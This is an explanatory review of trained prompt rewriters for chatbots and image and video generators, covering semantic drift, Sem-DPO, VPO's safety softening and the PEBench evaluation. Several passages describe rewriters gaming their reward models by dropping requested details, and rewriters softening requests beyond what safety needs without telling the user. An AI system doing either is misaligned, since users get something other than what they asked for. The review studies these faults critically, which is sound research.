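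The method chooses a prompt and a number of samples together from a fixed list, repeatedly eliminating the worse half of the combinations. It learns from reward-model scores and correctness checks instead of pairwise comparisons. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, its reward after subtracting the cost of sampling was up to 50% higher than that from optimizing the prompt alone. A trained rewriter could likewise produce prompts poorly suited to voting if its training rewards a single answer but the finished product takes a vote among several.

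### Whether newer models still benefit

The main experiments in all of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier to answer the prompts, so they don't measure how much rewriting helps current models. The closest evidence is how models score on the unmodified prompts in IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions that Singhal and colleagues used. GPT-4o satisfied 81.3% of the instructions, GPT-4.1 satisfied 87.2% and GPT-5 satisfied 93.5%. A perfect rewriter could therefore add at most 6.5 points to GPT-5's score, compared with 18.7 points to GPT-4o's.

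BPO's smaller gains on GPT-4 than on gpt-3.5-turbo fit the same pattern. But a more capable model doesn't always benefit less, especially when the task leaves more room for improvement than a list of simple instructions does. The medical question rewriter increased the share of required facts most for GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, and Llama 2 Chat gained about as much from BPO at 70 billion parameters as at 7 billion.

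Newer models can also fail because a prompt omits something they have no way of knowing. In PrefPO's tests, GPT-5 scored 9% on counting objects with a basic prompt, compared with 75% for GPT-4o, because of a problem with its answer format. A prompt that specified the format more clearly would probably recover most of the lost points without improving the model's counting.

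## Keeping a rewritten prompt faithful and safe

A prompt rewriter can win comparisons by changing what the user asked for. For example, if the request is "an old fisherman mending a net", a rewrite that leaves out the net may produce a cleaner picture, because fingers tangled in a net are hard to draw. A judge who sees the original request should object to the missing net, but one who also rewards beauty may prefer that picture anyway. Researchers call a rewritten prompt's departure from the request's meaning semantic drift.

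The KL penalty doesn't prevent drift, because it constrains the probabilities of words, not their meaning. Suppose the reference rewriter leaves out the net in 1 in 20 rewrites, and the pictures without it score 0.5 points higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal rewriter leaves it out 89% of the time. The penalty can even be smaller for the less faithful of two rewrites. Changing "left" to "right" reverses a layout but changes only one token, so it can be penalized far less than a faithful but unusual rewording of the whole sentence.

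Rewriters trained on rewards can drift from the user's request. In *VPO*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used Promptist to rewrite prompts for the video generator CogVideoX-5B, and the generator's VBench score for showing several requested objects together fell from 45.7% to 18.3%. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports that another trained rewriter, BeautifulPrompt, tends to omit critical information.

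Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, define the task as finding the highest-scoring prompt that keeps the request's meaning. They used an AI judge to check rewrites of one set of 64 requests for changes in style, objects, attributes, counts and relations. The judge found each kind of change in 7.8–15.6% of Promptist's rewrites (five to ten prompts), but found none in those from their own method, RATTPO, which searches for a prompt separately for each request. This doesn't show that searching is safer than training, because RATTPO uses a recent language model instructed to preserve the meaning, while Promptist is based on GPT-2.

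The judge's standard also permits many additions. In one example, RATTPO turned "A car drives on a road" into a classic cream-colored car in the Mediterranean countryside, with olive trees and lavender fields. The rewrite includes everything requested, but a user who had imagined a city street would consider it drift. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open image generator, recommends that a rewriter leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged, so that rewriting can improve results without ever making them worse. This works only if the rewriter can detect when a user has deliberately kept a prompt short.

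### Giving less weight to pairs that drift

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, changed the DPO loss to reduce drift. A frozen embedding model turns the request x and the chosen prompt p_w into vectors that represent their meaning. The method then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

exp(−α d(x, p_w)),

where d is the cosine distance between the two vectors and α sets how sharply the weight falls. With the paper's setting of α = 8, a chosen prompt at distance 0.1 gets a weight of 0.45, and one at distance 0.3 gets 0.09. A developer can compute the weights before training, so the method costs little more than DPO.

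In the ideal case, this weight acts as a penalty on drift. If a judge compares the same two prompts many times, the weighted loss is lowest when the gap between their implicit rewards is

r₁ − r₂ − α(d₁ − d₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the prompts' Bradley-Terry scores and d₁ and d₂ their distances from the request. Suppose the judge prefers a prompt at distance 0.3 to one at distance 0.1 in 80% of comparisons. With α = 8, the trained rewriter gives the more distant prompt only a 45% chance of winning.

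This argument holds only if both verdicts occur for the same pair. Most preference datasets, apparently including this one, have only one verdict per pair, so the best margin is unlimited whatever the weight. A pair whose chosen prompt has drifted still trains the rewriter to drift, only more weakly. The weight therefore mostly determines which pairs have the most influence before training stops.

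In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and ImageReward labeled the pairs using the resulting pictures. The table shows CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches the original request, for 200 requests from each dataset.

| Prompts | COCO | DiffusionDB | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.268 |
| After SFT | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.242 |
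| After DPO | 0.256 | 0.248 | 0.255 |
| After Sem-DPO | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.273 |

Sem-DPO scored 2–7% higher than DPO here, and 4–10% higher when GPT-2 was the rewriter. These gains are smaller than the 8–12% reported in the paper's abstract. On the preference score HPS v2.1, the gains over DPO were 6–10% with Qwen and 0.5–12% with GPT-2, but no people judged the pictures.

Sem-DPO has a much smaller advantage over the user's own prompt. It raised the CLIP score by only 1–2% with Qwen, and with GPT-2 it scored below the original prompts on two of the three datasets. The SFT rewriter matched the requests worst on every dataset, so imitation probably caused most of the drift and DPO reversed part of it.

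A larger α doesn't always make the prompts more faithful. The CLIP score peaked at about 0.272 with α = 4 and fell to 0.266 with α = 15, probably because such steep weights leave few pairs with much influence. Mohamed and colleagues recommend 4 when preserving meaning matters most and 8 when more attractive pictures justify a small loss of meaning.

### A bound that doesn't limit drift

Mohamed and colleagues also offer what they call the first guarantee against semantic drift. Let e(x) and e(p) be the embeddings of the request and the rewritten prompt, and let E(G(p)) be the embedding of the picture that the generator makes from p. Their result is

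‖e(x) − E(G(p))‖ ≤ ‖e(x) − e(p)‖ + ‖e(p) − E(G(p))‖.

This is the triangle inequality. The distance from the request to the picture can't exceed the distance from the request to the prompt plus the distance from the prompt to the picture. It holds for any prompt, including one from ordinary DPO or one unrelated to the request. As a prompt drifts, its distance from the request grows, and the limit grows with it. A guarantee for Sem-DPO would require a proof that training keeps this distance small, which the paper doesn't provide.

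The proof also assumes that the second term is small, meaning that the generator always draws roughly what the prompt describes. *Boogu-Image-0.1* shows that two prompts can be very close in meaning and still give quite different pictures. In its example, two Chinese prompts ask for a dragon and a phoenix in paper-cut style and differ by one character, which means "and". The extra character breaks up a fixed idiom that the model had learned as a unit, and the picture changes markedly.

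### Checking the text before judging the video

VPO takes a more direct approach, in which a language model reads each rewritten prompt and looks for faults. Its lead author also led the work on BPO, the rewriter for chatbots described in the previous section. Cheng and colleagues want a rewritten prompt to be harmless, accurate and helpful, where accurate means true to the request except where safety requires a change. Training has four steps:

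1. GPT-4o writes a detailed prompt for each of about 10,000 requests from real users, then criticizes it and corrects any faults it finds. Llama 3 8B learns to imitate the results through SFT.
2. The SFT model writes four prompts for each of another 10,000 or so requests. When GPT-4o finds a fault in one, its corrected version becomes the chosen output and the faulty prompt the rejected one. These are the text-level pairs.
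3. The video generator renders the prompts that pass this check, and the reward model VisionReward scores the videos. Two prompts form a video-level pair if their scores differ by more than 0.5.
4. DPO trains the rewriter on both kinds of pairs, about 5,000 in all.

Only prompts that pass the text check are compared on video quality, so within these pairs an attractive video can't make up for a missing detail. POET instead adds up the judges' votes, which is why adding an aesthetics judge could cancel most of its gain in matching the request.

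GPT-4o then checked rewrites of 500 difficult requests. These are the percentages for the rewriters trained with CogVideoX-5B, alongside GPT-4o itself as a rewriter:

| Rewriter | No fault | Unsafe | Imprecise | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with example rewrites | 86.4 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| VPO after SFT only | 93.8 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| VPO with video-level pairs only | 92.8 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
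| VPO with both kinds of pairs | 94.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

Without the text-level pairs, unsafe rewrites rise from 0.4% to 1.2%, or from two requests to six. With the smaller CogVideoX-2B, they rise from three to ten. These numbers are small but consistent, and suggest that training on video quality alone can undo some of the safety learned in SFT. Most of VPO's advantage over GPT-4o comes from the SFT stage. GPT-4o also wrote and corrected the training prompts, so it may miss the same faults again when it judges the results.

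Human raters judged the videos for 200 requests from T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts that test for unsafe content, because GPT-4o often refused to judge them. They rated many more of VPO's videos completely safe than of the videos made from prompts that untrained language models wrote. Training without the text-level pairs made the videos less safe than SFT alone did, which agrees with GPT-4o's counts.

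The text check didn't make the videos worse. On MonetBench, an automatic video benchmark, CogVideoX-5B scored 3.77 with the original requests, 4.12 with the rewriter trained only on video-level pairs and 4.15 with the full version. In human comparisons, VPO improved the win rate by 37.5% over the original requests and by 14% over CogVideoX's official rewriting method.

Cheng and colleagues also fed VPO's output back into the rewriter three more times. The MonetBench score stayed between 4.15 and 4.18, so they conclude that VPO tends to preserve a prompt that is already good. Quality survived the repeated rewriting, but the scores don't show whether the fourth version still described what the user had asked for.

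### VPO against Diffusion-DPO

Cheng and colleagues also compared VPO with Diffusion-DPO, which trains the generator itself. Both methods used CogVideoX-5B, and the Diffusion-DPO model received prompts rewritten by the official method. Both improved on the original generator with official rewriting. VPO beat Diffusion-DPO, and combining them gave the best results.

VisionReward scored the videos in this comparison, and it had also supplied the scores for VPO's video-level training pairs. VPO may therefore have learned VisionReward's biases along with real improvements in quality. People preferred VPO's videos to those from the official rewriting method, but the researchers don't report a human comparison with Diffusion-DPO. The result is good evidence that a rewriter can compete with training the generator, but only weak evidence that it works better.

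The gain from combining prompt rewriting with generator training is more plausible, since BPO also improved chatbots already trained with DPO. A rewriter can supply a detail the user left out, and training the generator can improve how it draws that detail. The size of the gain is still uncertain because VisionReward also judged that comparison.

### When softening a request goes too far

One of VPO's test requests describes a dimly lit hospital room where patients with exposed wounds and broken bones lie motionless on a floor slick with blood and medical waste. VPO's rewrite keeps the dim room but shifts the focus to compassionate professionals in a calm, sterile interior. Cheng and colleagues present this as a way to make a harmful prompt appropriate while keeping its context. But besides removing the gore, the rewrite replaces the neglect the user described with good care.

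That may be the right result in an app for children, but for someone making a war film or a campaign about hospital conditions, it is nearly the opposite of what they asked for. Under VPO's instructions, GPT-4o must change anything "disturbing" and any "sensitive topics", as well as pornography and violence. Those categories cover much ordinary drama and news.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which it calls minimal semantic editing. The rewrite removes the unsafe action, attribute or intent and keeps the subject, scene, style, lighting, viewpoint and composition. The method discards edits that change the main meaning in other ways. The paper uses this rule to build matched safe and harmful prompts for steering an image generator, but the rule is also a useful test for a rewriter that serves users. In the hospital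 example, it would allow bandages over the wounds and a clean floor, but the patients would stay motionless and the room grim.

Softening a prompt seems defensible as protection when the service would otherwise have to refuse the request, the edit removes only the forbidden element, and the user can see the new prompt. It overrides the user when the service permits the content anyway, or when the unsafe element is the whole point of the request, because no small edit can then preserve what the user wanted. In the second case, refusing is more honest than making a different video without telling the user.

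Other systems limit how often they rewrite prompts for safety. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) rewrites only prompts that a detector has flagged, with separate instructions for each category of risk, and uses the new prompt only if it passes a second safety check. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) checks both the prompt and the generated picture, and keeps the user's prompt if both are safe. Checking the text alone would miss cases where a harmless prompt produces a harmful picture. The method's instructions include the example of "a cute puppy" producing a violent scene.

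Excessive softening is also hard to measure. VPO's definition of accuracy makes an exception for safety, so its 94.8% accuracy could include rewrites that changed far more than safety required. Sem-DPO's weight, by contrast, would reduce the influence of the pairs that teach safety, because a safe version of a harmful request is often far from the original in meaning. A developer who wanted to combine the methods would need to exempt those pairs.

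Rewriting also protects only requests that pass through the rewriter, so anyone with direct access to the frozen generator can bypass it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* therefore treats cleaning up unsafe prompts as a first line of moderation.

### Scoring prompts without making videos

Judging a rewriter by its videos is slow, and it mixes the rewriter's mistakes with the generator's. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, introduce PEBench, which scores the rewritten prompts directly. It has 1,100 requests, of which 500 are text only and the rest come with images or videos for reference. GPT-5.4 checks each rewritten prompt against 24 criteria, noting minor and major problems, and combines them into three scores:

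- **Semantic fidelity** measures whether the prompt keeps what the user specified, including subjects, actions, dialogue, camera instructions and text on screen.
- **Internal consistency** measures whether the prompt makes sense as a whole. For example, a character's clothes shouldn't change between shots without a reason.
- **Directorial creation** measures whether the prompt gives the generator a usable plan for shots, timing, camera, editing, lighting, performance and sound.

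These are the results for text-only requests. Internal consistency was between 87 and 96 for every rewriter tested, so the table leaves it out.

| Prompts | Semantic fidelity | Directorial creation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.00 | 33.56 |
| SCMAPR | 87.92 | 49.18 |
| WanPE-397B | 74.89 | 78.97 |
| H3-Context-IR | 67.34 | 76.73 |
| VPO | 62.80 | 33.07 |
| Prompt-A-Video, CogVideoX version | 56.48 | 29.66 |

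An original prompt scores 100 on fidelity by definition, so rewriting it can't raise the score. Any loss of fidelity has to be weighed against what the rewrite adds. By this measure, VPO loses 37 points of fidelity and adds no directorial detail.

PEBench is a hard test for VPO, a system from early 2025. VPO's training prompts were single paragraphs of about 100 words, while half of PEBench's text-only requests are longer than 237 tokens, and some are scripts with many shots. A rewriter that compresses a long script into a paragraph has to drop something, and VPO kept the requested actions and story without any problem in only 45.6% of cases. Directorial creation also rewards timed shots and sound design, which VPO's training didn't aim for. The score therefore shows that VPO is a poor fit for current video generators, but not that it failed at its original task. PEBench has no safety criterion,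 so a rewriter gets no credit for softening a harmful request.

SCMAPR has the highest fidelity of the rewriters without any preference training. In *SCMAPR* (2026), one language-model agent splits the request into small facts, such as the presence of a cat, and another checks whether the rewritten prompt still implies each of them. If a fact is missing, the system revises the prompt. This check can work alongside a trained rewriter, but it requires more language-model calls for each request.

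Prompt rewriting often fails to preserve camera instructions. SCMAPR followed them without any problem in 87.2% of cases, WanPE-397B in 57.4% and VPO in 45.0%. A user who asks for a static camera therefore has good reason to read the rewritten prompt before paying for a video.

### How far to trust the scores

To check GPT-5.4's judgments, Shao and colleagues recruited 60 experts to compare pairs of rewritten prompts without knowing which system had written them. The experts also compared videos that two generators, Wan3.0 and MiniMax-H3, made from the prompts. For text-only requests, the rank correlation between PEBench's scores and the experts' rankings was 0.82–0.96 for prompts and 0.81–0.95 for videos, where 1 means identical rankings. When an AI model scored the prompts without the detailed criteria, the correlation for prompts was only 0.46–0.62.

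These figures cover eleven systems, including the original prompts. The correlations for requests with reference images or videos were 1.0, but those tests ranked only four and three systems, respectively. With three systems, a random ranking would be perfect one time in six. The validation also compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how reliable the score is for a single prompt. Because the experts judged each quality separately, the validation also doesn't show how much fidelity a user would give up for better directing.

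The longest rewritten prompts scored lower on directorial creation than the shortest in MiniMax's H3-Context-IR, the only system whose outputs Shao and colleagues compared by length. They divided the outputs into four groups by length. For text-only requests, the shortest quarter averaged 395 tokens and scored 79.32, while the longest averaged 861 tokens and scored 74.13. Between the shortest and longest quarters, the score fell by 7.8 points for requests with a first image and by 10.1 for those with other references.

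This doesn't prove that length lowers quality, because difficult requests probably lead to longer prompts. H3-Context-IR also scored 5.5 points lower on directorial creation when users asked for three or more shots than when they asked for one. The finding about length does make it harder to argue from the growth of POET's prompts that length itself improves prompts.

### Learning from captions of real videos

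WanPE-397B has by far the best balance of the two scores in the table, and its training used no preference pairs. In *WanPE*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual way of making training examples. They started with about 1.05 million real video clips, which a captioning model described shot by shot, with timings, camera movement, lighting and sound. GPT-5.4 then wrote a short request that each caption would satisfy. In SFT, the rewriter learned to produce the caption from the request. The captions describe films and other real footage, so they show how the parts of a scene fit together, and they resemble the text video generators train on.

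Training on captions alone produced a rewriter that often ignored its instructions. It scored 75.5 out of 100 for fidelity on the team's own test of 249 requests. The team then trained it with GRPO on about 15,000 requests, using another language model to score how well each rewritten prompt preserved the user's requirements. Fidelity rose to 97.6, as judged by a different model, and the share of outputs counted as failures fell from 36.9% to 2.8%. The videos also improved, although the reward depended only on the text. In blind comparisons by film experts, the score rose from 42.70 to 49.69, with a win counted as one point and a tie between two good videos as half a point.

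Fidelity is not enough to predict which videos people prefer. Zhu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite requests using an instruction that experts had refined over 27 versions. Gemini's prompts scored 90.7 on fidelity, compared with 75.5 for the caption-trained rewriter before GRPO. But the experts, who could see the user's request while judging, gave videos made from Gemini's prompts a score of 39.49 and those made from the caption-trained rewriter's prompts 49.86.

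The benefit of rewriting grew with the length of the video. WanPE-397B raised the experts' score over the original requests by 10.66 points for 5-second videos and 18.84 points for 15-second ones. For 30-second videos, the score rose from 9.38 to 60.24. A short request leaves more of a long video unspecified, so a cautious rewriter that returns most prompts unchanged would lose much of this benefit.

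Alibaba's Wan team built WanPE and PEBench, and the same two researchers head both author lists. Eight of PEBench's nine fidelity criteria closely match what WanPE's GRPO reward measured, and the exception is on-screen text. The directorial criteria also reward timed shots, transitions and sound design, which WanPE learned to write from its captions. Even so, SCMAPR beats WanPE on fidelity, and H3-Context-IR comes within about two points of it on directorial creation. Until another group repeats the comparison, WanPE's large lead over VPO is more convincing than its narrow lead over H3-Context-IR.
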